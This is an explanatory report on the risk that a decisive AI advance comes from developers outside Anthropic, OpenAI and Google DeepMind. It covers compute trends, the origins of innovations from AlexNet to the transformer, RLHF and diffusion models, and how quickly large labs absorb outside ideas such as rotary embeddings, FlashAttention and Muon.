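# The risk that an AI breakthrough comes from outside the safety-focused frontier labs

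## What is the worry, and what does it assume?

A handful of companies train the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and a few of them publish plans for keeping those systems from causing a catastrophe. Some people who study AI risk fear that the next decisive idea will instead come from a university group, a small company or a state programme that takes fewer precautions. They add that an idea spreads more easily than the computing power needed to exploit it, so other careless developers could soon copy the discovery. The fear rests on several separate assumptions about how AI advances.

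### Compute and methods

Developers make a modern AI model by training it. The model makes predictions about an enormous amount of data, and a procedure repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) to make the predictions less wrong. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict text this way and then go through further training that makes them useful. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, names compute, data and algorithms as the three main inputs.

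Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, test or run AI systems. They often measure it in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) identifies GPT-4's training run, by OpenAI, as the first to pass 10²⁵ FLOP.

An algorithmic insight is a method or design idea that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to train. The RAND report's examples include the transformer (the 2017 network design that underlies today's language models) and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve it after the main training. Some insights apply only once a model is running, such as having it work through a problem step by step before it answers.

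Both compute and methods have improved quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute a language model needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, a gain of roughly threefold a year. Meanwhile, developers of frontier models increased their training compute about fivefold a year. Later estimates of the gain from methods are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, from the research institute Epoch AI, puts it at about sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates 16 to 60 times a year. That figure is for catching up, measured by how fast the least compute any developer has used to reach a given level of capability falls.

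These averages combine ideas with very different effects. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits the transformer with a gain of 10 to 50 times at large scale, but multi-query attention, a later refinement, with no saving in training. At a rate of threefold a year, the transformer's gain equals 2 to 3.5 years of ordinary progress.

A paradigm shift is a change in the basic way AI systems learn or are built, rather than an improvement to existing language models. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) borrows the word "paradigm" from Giovanni Dosi's theory of technological change and calls the present one "Big Compute". Under this paradigm, capability and danger both rise with the number of operations, so anyone who wants to manage the danger can watch a few large computing clusters. Writers differ on what counts as a new paradigm. Caputo (2025),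 in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, counts the turn to "reasoning" models, which use extra compute when answering, as a shift away from the paradigm of ever larger initial training runs. Under the stricter definition above, a reasoning model is an improved language model, and the shift has not happened yet.

### Who has the compute, and who is an outsider

Few organisations have bulk compute because it is expensive. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020, according to Pilz and colleagues, and reportedly up to $100 million training GPT-4. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, and that Anthropic and OpenAI rent almost all of their compute.

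The use of AI chips is less concentrated than their ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each developer used in December 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 AI chip: 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These estimates have wide ranges, such as 1 million to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind. Perhaps 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents were running worldwide at the time, so the five developers together probably used less than half, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out. Epoch AI expects the top labs' share to grow. Much of the remaining computing power runs other systems, such as those that recommend posts and advertisements.

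A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its day. A safety-focused frontier lab also has a published safety framework and staff who work on severe risks, which in practice means Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People dispute whether these three companies deserve the label "safety-focused", and outsiders have trouble checking. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". This report uses the label only to identify the three companies, without judging their conduct.

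An outsider is any developer other than those three. This includes university groups, startups and state programmes, as well as Meta, whose AI lab had nearly as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Outsiders may have ties to the frontier labs. In September 2026, for example, Daws (2026) reported in *ChatGPT pioneer launches Jev model for programmatic logic* that TypeSafe, a startup whose founder helped to invent ChatGPT, had launched a model.

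### Four claims

With these terms in place, the worry comes apart into a chain:

1. A new idea could matter more than further scaling, that is, than putting more compute behind existing methods.
2. The idea could arise among outsiders.
3. Those outsiders could exploit it before the large labs take it up, or could spread it to everyone.
4. They would take fewer precautions than the safety-focused labs.

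The worry requires all four claims to be true, so it can be less likely than it seems even if each claim is plausible. If each had a 50 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 6 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be about 41 percent.

If scaling matters more than any new idea, the most dangerous systems will come from whoever has the most chips, and a government can find those systems by tracking the chips. The growth figures above are only partial evidence against this, because they combine many improvements, most of them modest, and a steady stream of modest improvements favours large research staffs. The worry assumes that a single idea could outweigh a large difference in compute.

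If outsiders will not find such an idea, the remaining questions are how carefully the leading labs behave and how well they keep their secrets. Pilz and colleagues give a reason to expect this: companies with large compute budgets can afford big teams and attract top researchers, so they often discover better methods first. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026) mostly argues for a different point, but it includes a consideration on the other side. Alexander writes that the frontier labs will not risk pursuing new paradigms as long as language models keep improving with scale. That would leave the search for new paradigms largely to other people.

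The claim about timing is that an outsider could have a head start and that the idea could reach everyone, and a critic has to rebut both parts. The usual reply is absorption, in which a large lab takes up the outsider's idea through reading, hiring, licensing or purchase. If absorption is fast, the first powerful system built on the idea will come with whatever precautions the large labs practise. This answers the concern about a head start, but not the concern that the idea could reach everyone.

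Finally, outsiders and the leading labs might be equally careful or equally careless. Where a breakthrough came from would then make no difference to the danger, and a safety policy aimed only at outsiders would have little point.

### Three versions of the worry

People who voice this fear do not all picture the same events, and an answer to one version can miss another entirely.

In the small-team version, a few researchers find a method so efficient that they need hardly any compute to build something dangerous. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) takes the extreme form of this view, that a single consumer graphics chip might be enough. A milder form appears in *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* (2025), a forum post that singles out the Hierarchical Reasoning Model from the small company Sapient. That model had achieved striking scores on visual puzzles with only 27 million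 parameters, and the post predicted that a scaled-up descendant would rival large language models while learning continuously. Skeptical commenters replied that the model had shown nothing yet in language, mathematics or coding, and that its designers would have applied it to language if they had seen an easy way to do so. The exchange shows how much the small-team version assumes, since a single idea must work across many kinds of task and need very little compute. If someone did find such an idea, the large labs might have no time to absorb it.

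The well-funded version of the worry requires a less extraordinary idea. A large company or a state programme makes the discovery, keeps it quiet, and has enough compute to turn it into a lead over the safety-focused labs. Absorption is a strong answer to this version. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but by Alexander's account most of that time went on scaling up, which the industry has now done. Any frontier lab willing to bet on a new paradigm could quickly give it enough compute to train models the size of a human brain, so the rival would keep its lead only about as long as it kept the discovery secret. It is hard to say how long that would be, and a state programme may be able to control its staff and papers more tightly than a company can.

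The published-idea version of the worry does not require any developer to have a lead. Someone posts the method openly, or it leaks, and careless developers use it alongside careful ones. The problem remains even if large labs absorb the idea within weeks. A simple model from Pilz and colleagues shows why. They write the performance of an AI model as *p = f(i)*, where *i* is the money a developer spends on training compute and *f* improves over time as chips become cheaper and methods better. When *f* improves, any given budget buys more performance, which they call the performance effect, and any given level of performance takes a smaller budget, which they call the access effect.

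Suppose a published method cuts the necessary compute tenfold. A large lab with 10²⁶ FLOP can then train a model that would have taken 10²⁷, and a small developer with 10²⁴ can train one that would have taken 10²⁵. The lab still has a hundred times as much compute and will be the first to reach each new ability, including dangerous ones. But if models become able to help design a biological weapon at the level that used to take 10²⁵ FLOP, the small developer can now train a model with that ability.

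The number of such developers then keeps growing as the compute needed to match a given capability falls. If that requirement falls threefold a year, a developer with a hundredth of a leading lab's compute needs a little over four years to reach the lab's present level. At the top of MIRI's range, it needs about thirteen months. Sytsma (2026) argues in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that as a demonstrated capability becomes cheaper to reproduce, more actors find it worth having, which widens the gap between the number who want it and the number a government will tolerate.

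Even here, absorption gains time. A lab that is ahead can use its better models for defence, for instance by finding flaws in software before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues name two situations in which better models stop providing this protection. One is a field such as biotechnology, where attack may be so much easier than defence that a better model cannot make up the difference. The other is a task with a performance ceiling, where the leader has little left to gain and everyone else catches up.

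### If language models are not the danger

Many people doubt that language models will ever become dangerous, which is less reassuring than some of them think. If they are right, and dangerous AI is possible at all, it will be a system nobody has built yet, and experience with language models may be of little help in predicting how it will behave or who will build it.

The breakthrough might also arrive sooner than the phrase "a new paradigm" suggests. Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *T* years has an even chance of lasting another *T*. Under this rule, the chance that it ends within the next *t* years is *t/(T + t)*. The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote, so the chance of an equally important successor within three years is 3/12, or 25 percent. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to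 2010, the same formula gives a 25 percent chance within about five years.

The rule is crude, and its result depends on which inventions one counts as landmarks. A sceptic could also argue that the success of language models is the main reason anyone expects very powerful AI soon, so that expectation should weaken if they stall. Halving Alexander's figure to account for this would still leave it at one in eight.

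Alexander predicts that if scaling ever stops yielding progress, the frontier labs will spend a few confused months trying out proposals that "they already have lying around" and then carry on, rather than lose the new paradigm to outsiders. But any proposals that outsiders have published are available to everyone else too. Caputo sees two ways the industry could develop after such a shift. Progress might come to depend on scattered breakthroughs by many smaller developers. Regulators would struggle to track these developers with rules based on scale, such as the European Union's presumption that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Or companies might find a new way to turn compute into progress, which would return the advantage to those with the most compute.

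## Where did past AI breakthroughs come from?

The claim that outsiders could find the next decisive idea is the easiest of the four to check against history, because AI researchers published most of their methods until about 2023. One way to check it is to identify who invented each technique used in a modern language model. Another is to trace the field's few largest changes from the first paper to the first powerful system.

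### The ideas inside two open models

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or in DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and both developers described their methods in unusual detail. The list covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each innovation, Barnett recorded the original paper's country and whether it came from industry or a university.

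Twenty-nine of the 36 ideas came from industry and seven from universities. Some of the university ideas are basic tools. Byte-pair encoding, from Edinburgh, cuts text into the fragments a model reads, and AdamW, from Freiburg, is a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training.

"Industry" includes many companies besides the safety-focused labs. Going by the affiliations on the papers, Google produced six of the 29 industry innovations, DeepMind and OpenAI one each, and Anthropic none. (DeepMind ran largely on its own within Google's parent company until it merged with Google's main AI lab in 2023.) Meta produced six, DeepSeek five, and Microsoft and Nvidia three each. The other four came from four different companies, including Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese startup that developed a popular way of representing word order in a transformer. Some teams mixed company and university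 staff, so another reader might classify an entry or two differently. On this count, 28 of the 36 innovations, or 78 percent, came from outside the safety-focused labs.

That figure probably overstates outsiders' contribution, because developers tend to cite their own work, as Barnett points out, and both of these models come from outsiders. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations listed for DeepSeek-V3. The effect is not large, though. Excluding everything Meta or DeepSeek invented, outsiders still produced 17 of the remaining 25 innovations. Only five innovations appear in both models, and self-citation cannot explain any of them, because they came from Google (the transformer), Microsoft, Zhuiyi, Edinburgh and Freiburg.

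Secrecy is a bigger problem for Barnett's list. The last entry from Google, DeepMind or OpenAI dates from May 2023, and the twelve entries since then came from other developers. The three labs probably kept inventing things but stopped disclosing them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that now withhold the training code, size and training time of some of their largest systems. If one of these labs found a method in 2022 and didn't disclose it, and DeepSeek found it again in 2024, the list would credit DeepSeek.

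The list also gives every entry the same weight, so the transformer counts as much as an experiment in which DeepSeek confirmed that a training trick from OpenAI worked. Innovations differ enormously in how much compute they save, so a count of ideas is a poor guide to who contributed most.

### An earlier count with a different answer

In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) checked which of 26 innovations were used in each of the ten largest language models with good public documentation as of June 2023. Google originated 14 of the innovations, OpenAI five and Meta three. In total, the ten models adopted Google's innovations 55 times, OpenAI's 19 times and Meta's 13 times. Google and OpenAI account for 19 of the 26 innovations, or 73 percent, even without DeepMind, which the study counted separately. In Barnett's list, Google, DeepMind and OpenAI together account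 for 22 percent.

The treatment of universities by itself explains little of the difference between the two results. Cottier and colleagues wanted to compare companies, so they left out innovations that had only academic authors, such as Adam, the forerunner of AdamW. Dropping the seven university entries from Barnett's list raises the three labs' share to only 28 percent.

The choice of techniques and models matters more. Cottier and colleagues focused on model design and training, including later steps such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. The original transformer paper alone accounts for three of their entries. Barnett's list has 16 entries on arithmetic that takes less compute or spreading the work across many chips, which are specialities of Microsoft and Nvidia. Self-citation has the opposite effect in the older study, because four of its ten models came from Google or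 DeepMind.

Making similar choices with Barnett's list, one after another, turns one result into the other:

| Entries from Barnett's list | Total | From Google, DeepMind or OpenAI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 36 | 8 | 22% |
| Without efficiency and multi-chip methods | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Also without Meta's and DeepSeek's own inventions | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Also without university inventions | 7 | 6 | 86% |

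Seven entries are too few to make the last percentage reliable, and Cottier and colleagues call their own choices of innovations, origins and models "somewhat arbitrary". Still, the two studies are compatible. Google and OpenAI led other companies on the core design of language models up to 2023, but they made up a minority of the whole effort when universities, chip-level engineering and rival developers are included.

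### Who writes the papers and who builds the systems

Companies build most finished AI systems that are considered notable. They built 87 of the 95 models from 2025 on Epoch AI's list of notable models, by Stanford HAI's count. Universities built one on their own and five jointly with companies. A model qualifies for the list if it improved on the state of the art, attracted many citations or over a million monthly users, was historically significant, or cost over a million dollars to train, according to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026).

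The companies in the same data include more than the safety-focused labs. OpenAI built 19 of the 95 models, Google 12 and Anthropic seven, or 40 percent in total, while Alibaba built 11. The criteria on users and cost also favour companies, since few university groups have a million users or a million dollars for a training run.

Universities produced 68 percent of AI publications in 2024, compared with 11 percent for industry. Industry wrote 17 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021, but only six of the top 100 of 2024. Some of this drop may be due to companies keeping more of their research secret rather than having fewer ideas.

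*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar split in 25 years of papers. All-industry teams were several times more likely to produce state-of-the-art models, while papers by all-academic teams were several times more likely to be unconventional. The pattern held after controlling for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige. It only loosely fits the idea that a new paradigm would start at a university, because most unconventional papers lead nowhere, and it is much easier for a paper to be unusual than to change how the field works.

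Many people who might have made AI breakthroughs at universities now work in industry. About 70 percent of new AI PhDs took industry jobs by the early 2020s, up from 20 percent two decades before, according to Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research* (2023), an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management. University faculty numbers had stayed roughly flat since 2006, while industry hiring had grown eightfold.

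### Toronto, 2012

Counts like these give a breakthrough the same weight as any other paper, so it also helps to look at the clearest example of an outsider changing the field.

A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units and learns by adjusting the strength of the connections between them. Deep learning means using networks with many layers. According to the Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), AI researchers had largely given up on neural networks by the early 1970s, but cognitive scientists in San Diego revived them in the 1980s. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed the power of backpropagation, which compares a network's output with the right answer, then works backwards through the layers to correct each connection. Hinton moved to the University of Toronto the next year and continued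 working on neural networks for decades, far from the centres of mainstream AI.

The data and computing power that neural networks needed came from people who were not working on neural networks. Fei-Fei Li, at Stanford, led the creation of ImageNet, an enormous collection of photographs that online gig workers labelled by hand. From 2010 she ran an annual contest for computer programs to recognise what the pictures showed. Nvidia had made its graphics chips programmable for purposes other than video games, and they turned out to suit the repetitive arithmetic of neural networks.

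Ilya Sutskever, one of Hinton's graduate students, thought a network would keep improving with more data, and he persuaded a fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, to train one on ImageNet. Krizhevsky did this in a bedroom at his parents' house, on a computer with two Nvidia graphics cards that had sold for about $500 each. A training run took about a week (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012, slides for *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*), but Krizhevsky spent a year adjusting the network and retraining it.

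The result, AlexNet, had 60 million parameters and won the 2012 contest. It could make five guesses per picture, and all five were wrong only 15.3 percent of the time, almost 11 percentage points better than the runner-up. Many veterans of computer vision were sceptical when Krizhevsky presented it in Florence that October, but they soon changed their minds. Hsu writes that almost none of the leading papers in computer vision used neural networks before AlexNet, and almost all did afterwards.

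A year before AlexNet, Dan Cireşan and others in Jürgen Schmidhuber's lab in Switzerland trained a similar network on graphics chips, and it won four image-recognition contests. Those contests used smaller collections of pictures, and the field did not change course. The Toronto team behind AlexNet showed that the approach could win on a problem large enough that people could no longer ignore it.

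The large companies moved fast once they had seen this. Hinton and his two students set up a company, DNNresearch, which had few assets besides the three of them, and auctioned it in December 2012. According to a 3M company blog, the bidders were Google, Microsoft, China's Baidu and DeepMind, which was still independent, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. The University of Toronto announced the sale on 12 March, five months after the talk in Florence, in *U of T neural networks start-up acquired by Google* (2013).

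Google absorbed the team but did not gain control of the idea, because the method was already public. Hinton told the student newspaper The Varsity, in *Google acquires U of T start-up* (2013), that the deal let the three "publish whenever and whatever we like". Google could offer scale in return, and in AFP's *Google buys machine learning startup* (2013), Hinton looked forward to finding out "what we can do with very large-scale computation". Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021) recounts that the three stopped the auction while Baidu was still bidding, because they preferred to join Google.

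The purchase also shows how unreliable the categories in the counts can be. Cottier and colleagues credit Google with layer normalisation, a 2016 technique that keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range. Two of the paper's three authors worked at the University of Toronto, and the third, Hinton, by then worked for both the university and Google.

### From Montreal to Google to OpenAI

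The transformer grew out of work on machine translation. In 2014, a typical neural translation system used one network to encode a sentence, word by word, as a fixed-length list of numbers, and a second network to produce the translation from that list. These systems translated long sentences less well because a single list could not hold all the detail.

Dzmitry Bahdanau, a visiting student at the University of Montreal, found a way around this with Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio. They let the second network look back at the whole original sentence each time it wrote a word. To write word *i* of the translation, the network scores how relevant each original word *j* is. It turns the scores into weights *α*ᵢⱼ that add up to one, and then takes a weighted average:

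*c*ᵢ = Σⱼ *α*ᵢⱼ *h*ⱼ

Here *h*ⱼ is the list of numbers that stands for original word *j*, and *c*ᵢ is the blend that the network uses to write its next word. The network learns the scoring from examples, along with everything else, so nobody has to specify which words matter. This mechanism is called attention.

The Montreal network still had to read words in order, finishing each step before starting the next, so it made poor use of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, which drops word-by-word reading and relies on attention to connect the words. It relates every word in a passage to every other word at the same time, so training can process the whole passage in parallel. It beat the best previous systems at translating English into German and French. The experiment was tiny by later standards.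 Barnett notes that the researchers trained their models on one machine with eight Nvidia chips.

Google published the transformer design, and OpenAI, then less than three years old, used it to build the first GPT model in 2018. An OpenAI scientist said that two weeks with the transformer had brought more progress than the previous two years, according to Big Think, citing Wired. The first GPT had 117 million parameters, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. Google also used transformers widely, but OpenAI bet most heavily on making a text predictor as large as possible and seeing what it could do.

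OpenAI produced the first famous large language models, but it had invented neither attention nor the transformer, and it did not start out with Google's resources. Cottier and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's largest training run grew about a millionfold in six years, with help from a partnership with Microsoft. Anthropic, founded in 2021, had one of the three largest known training runs by 2023. An outsider with a good idea and a rich backer can become a frontier lab in a few years, so concern about outsiders shouldn't rest on the assumption that they will remain outsiders.

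### Human feedback and image generators

One important idea, reinforcement learning from human feedback, came largely from safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip looked better. They trained a model to predict these choices, then used that model's scores to train the robot. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach it a backflip.

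University researchers, notably Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin in 2009, had trained software with human approval before OpenAI made the approach work on large language models. By 2022 people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT followed later that year. OpenAI's work is the best counterexample to the idea that careful labs only adopt what others discover, though a slightly awkward one, because a method meant to keep AI under control also made it far more marketable.

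Diffusion models, which power many image generators, came from university research. To train one, researchers add random noise to pictures until nothing recognisable is left, and teach a network to remove the noise step by step. The network can then turn pure noise into a new picture. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley proposed this in 2015, but it drew little attention for several years. Further work at the same two universities in 2019 and 2020 made the pictures good enough to compete with those from other methods.

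OpenAI and Google then built large systems that could generate images from a user's description. They showed these systems to the public in the spring of 2022 but limited who could use them. That August, researchers in Munich and at the startup Runway released a comparable system called Stable Diffusion, using computing power from another startup, Stability AI. Anyone could download it and remove its safety filter. Of the cases here, this one comes closest to the published-idea version of the worry. The idea was public, outsiders found enough compute to use it, and the leading labs' precautions made a difference for about four months.

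### Having the idea and building the system

In most of these cases, university researchers had the original idea and a company built the first widely noticed system. Six years passed between the Montreal research on attention and GPT-3, and seven between the first diffusion paper and popular image generators. These gaps would probably be shorter today because companies have far more chips.

AlexNet is the exception, because the same three people had the approach and built the record-breaking system. They could do both because in 2012 two gaming graphics cards were enough to beat everybody else. That much hardware is no longer enough for general-purpose AI. Eastwood reports that by the early 2020s industry was building the largest model of the year 96 percent of the time. A small group could repeat the Toronto team's success today only with a method that needs far less compute than current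 ones, or with a partner that has a great many chips.

That partner need not be a safety-focused lab. Of Barnett's 29 industry innovations, 21 came from companies other than Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, which weakens the argument, sometimes made, that industry's dominance is a reason not to worry about outsiders. Even the other eight may not count as coming from safety-focused frontier labs, because the safety frameworks that define such labs are recent. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. No such lab existed when Google invented the transformer. The record can therefore show that today's safety-focused companies had a good share of the ideas, but not whether a lab with today's precautions is more or less inventive than its rivals.

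State programmes barely feature in this history except as a source of funding. Barnett's list contains no entry from a government laboratory. This is weak evidence about the future, because a secret programme would not publish its results, and governments in the 2010s had less reason to run one.

Changes in the field have also made it harder to predict where the next breakthrough will come from. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They measured how unevenly attention was spread over topics using the Gini coefficient, which runs from zero (perfect equality) to one (total concentration). It had barely moved for decades, then rose from 0.26 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2025. Of researchers' moves between the main areas of computer science, 54 percent were into AI.

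The paper argues that this crowding depletes the variety of approaches that the next breakthrough would have to come from. Its measure tracks keywords in abstracts, so it can't distinguish a field with fewer basic approaches from one where everybody uses the same fashionable words. If the argument is right, it has mixed implications for the risk of a breakthrough outside the frontier labs. With fewer people exploring alternatives, a new paradigm should take longer to arrive, but more of that exploration is left to researchers outside the mainstream, where neural networks once were. Lu and colleagues found no reliable way to identify those researchers in advance, either from citation patterns or from peer reviews.

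## How quickly do large labs take up ideas from outside?

Nobody can reliably predict who the next important outsider will be, so the large labs' main protection is to spot good ideas soon after they appear and use them. Some companies have published detailed recipes for their models, including where they found each method, so in a few cases the delay can be measured.

### Three ideas with known dates

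Each idea in this table came from outside the large AI labs, and each ended up in models with billions of parameters.

| Idea | Origin | First public description | First known use by a large developer | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary position embedding | Zhuiyi Technology, a startup in Shenzhen | April 2021 | Google's PaLM, April 2022 | 12 months |
| FlashAttention | Stanford University | May 2022 | Meta's LLaMA, February 2023 | 9 months |
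| Muon | Keller Jordan, an independent researcher, with collaborators | Late 2024 | Moonshot's Moonlight, February 2025 | Under 6 months |

Each delay in the table is shorter than the one before, but three cases are too few to establish a trend. Google is the only adopter in the table that counts as a safety-focused lab. Meta and Moonshot, a Chinese company, are outsiders, so the other two rows show only that ideas move quickly among AI companies in general.

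Because a transformer handles all the words at once, its designers have to supply the word order separately. *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed doing this with rotary position embedding. The method groups the numbers that represent a word into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates that point by an angle that grows with the word's position. A word at position *m* turns by *mθ* and a word at position *n* by *nθ*, so the score from comparing them depends on their positions only through (*m* − *n*)*θ*. The network can therefore detect how far apart two words are, wherever they occur in the passage.

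Jianlin Su had already described the method, rotary embeddings, in Chinese blog posts, and counting from those would add a few months at most to the delay. Volunteers at EleutherAI, a research group that builds open language models, read the posts and tried the idea. Their April 2021 write-up, *rotary embeddings*, reports that models with 1.4 billion parameters learned about 30 percent faster with the method than with the kind of position signal GPT-3 used. It added only 1 to 3 percent to the running time. A year later Google announced PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and used rotary embeddings, according to the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023). Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, call the method "a core component of modern Transformer architectures".

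FlashAttention changes how a chip computes attention without changing the answer. For a passage of *L* words, attention computes a table of *L*² scores, which standard software writes to the chip's main memory and reads back. *FlashAttention* (2022) describes how to process the table in small tiles that fit in a much faster memory on the chip itself. The arithmetic still grows with *L*², but the memory needed grows only with *L*. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention designs, reports that FlashAttention runs two to three times as fast as standard software.

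Meta trained LLaMA using the part of FlashAttention that calculates corrections to the model's weights (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023, *LLaMA*). Two months before that paper appeared, a Stanford team had announced a biomedical model with 2.7 billion parameters, and FlashAttention had nearly halved its training time.

Muon is an optimizer, a rule for changing a model's weights during training. AdamW, another optimizer, sets the size of each weight's change separately. Muon treats a whole layer's changes as a matrix and evens them out so that a few directions don't dominate. In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested the optimizer in an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it cut the record time by a factor of 1.35.

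Nobody knew whether Muon would work on larger models. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, reported in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) that it did once the company added weight decay, which keeps weights from growing too large, and adjusted the size of the updates. In Moonshot's experiments, Muon then needed about half as much compute as AdamW. Moonshot used it to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, and later the much larger Kimi K2. PyTorch, a standard software library for building neural networks, now includes both Jordan's version and Moonshot's, so any developer can try Muon with a few lines of code.

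Other important ideas are harder to date. State-space models read a text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size, which takes less computation than attention on long texts. University groups developed several versions over some years, so any delay would depend on which version one counts from.

It is hard to tell how quickly DeepSeek's American rivals took up its methods, because those labs seldom publish the methods behind their best models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites two of DeepSeek's methods, both used in its own models, as signs of good research taste. Multi-head latent attention compresses what a model stores about earlier words, so the model takes less memory to run. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to one question and learns from those that score above the group's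 average.

### What makes an idea easy to adopt

The delays in the table overstate how long the companies hesitated, because they run until each company announced a finished model and so include time spent on training and writing up. Touvron and colleagues calculated that the largest version of LLaMA needed about 21 days of training on 2,048 chips, and Epoch AI treats three months as a plausible length for a new training run today.

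All three ideas also fit into an ordinary transformer without much rebuilding. FlashAttention was an especially safe choice because it gives the same answer faster, so it cannot make the model worse. Barnett found that nine of the 36 innovations listed took negligible computation to develop. Some of these were faster ways to do equivalent mathematics, which a company can check without training a whole model. It would have to train one to check a replacement for attention.

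LLaMA's recipe also shows how old an idea can be when a company uses it. Besides FlashAttention, which was nine months old, it included a 2015 method for splitting text, AdamW from 2017 and a 2019 method for keeping the network's internal numbers in a steady range. Touvron and colleagues name the earlier model that inspired each of three changes to the transformer's design, crediting EleutherAI's GPT-Neo for rotary embeddings. Meta's researchers were evidently following what had worked in other people's models as well as reading the original papers. A lab may therefore not take up a promising idea until somebody has put it into a real system, but uptake can then be fast.

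### Reading, hiring, buying and testing

Reading is the easiest way to take up an idea, and a company may need little else. Muon is a recent example. Epoch AI points out that large labs still follow the academic literature and can copy open models just as smaller companies do. Labs can also use a method without knowing why it works. Su and colleagues listed as one advantage of rotary embeddings that the link between two words weakens as they get farther apart. *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* examines Gemma 7B, a Google model that uses rotary embeddings, and argues that this weakening is probably not the main reason they help.

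Hiring brings in knowledge that never reached a paper, such as which experiments failed. Jianlin Su, who had invented one outside idea, later joined Moonshot, a larger company, and helped it adopt another, Muon. He wrote an explanation of why Moonshot chose Muon, which Jordan and colleagues link to from their page. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) reports that in January 2026 OpenAI hired Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz from Thinking Machines Lab, a startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. An OpenAI executive said the move had been "in the works for several weeks". No public evidence shows which methods, if any, they brought with them.

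The large labs have an advantage in competing for researchers because they pay more. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. But people also leave large labs to found startups, and a researcher who believes strongly in an unpopular approach may care more about the freedom to pursue it than about salary.

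A lab can also buy or license a company's technology, as Google did when it bought the Toronto group behind the 2012 image-recognition breakthrough. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm, has a similar forecast for neolabs, which are recently founded AI companies that put research first. It thinks the most likely outcome is that a large technology company or frontier lab absorbs a neolab's staff and intellectual property, sometimes without buying the company outright. Radical Ventures invests in neolabs and would presumably prefer to predict that they will reach the frontier themselves, which makes its forecast more credible. It also warns that there are few natural buyers and that regulators are looking more closely at these deals.

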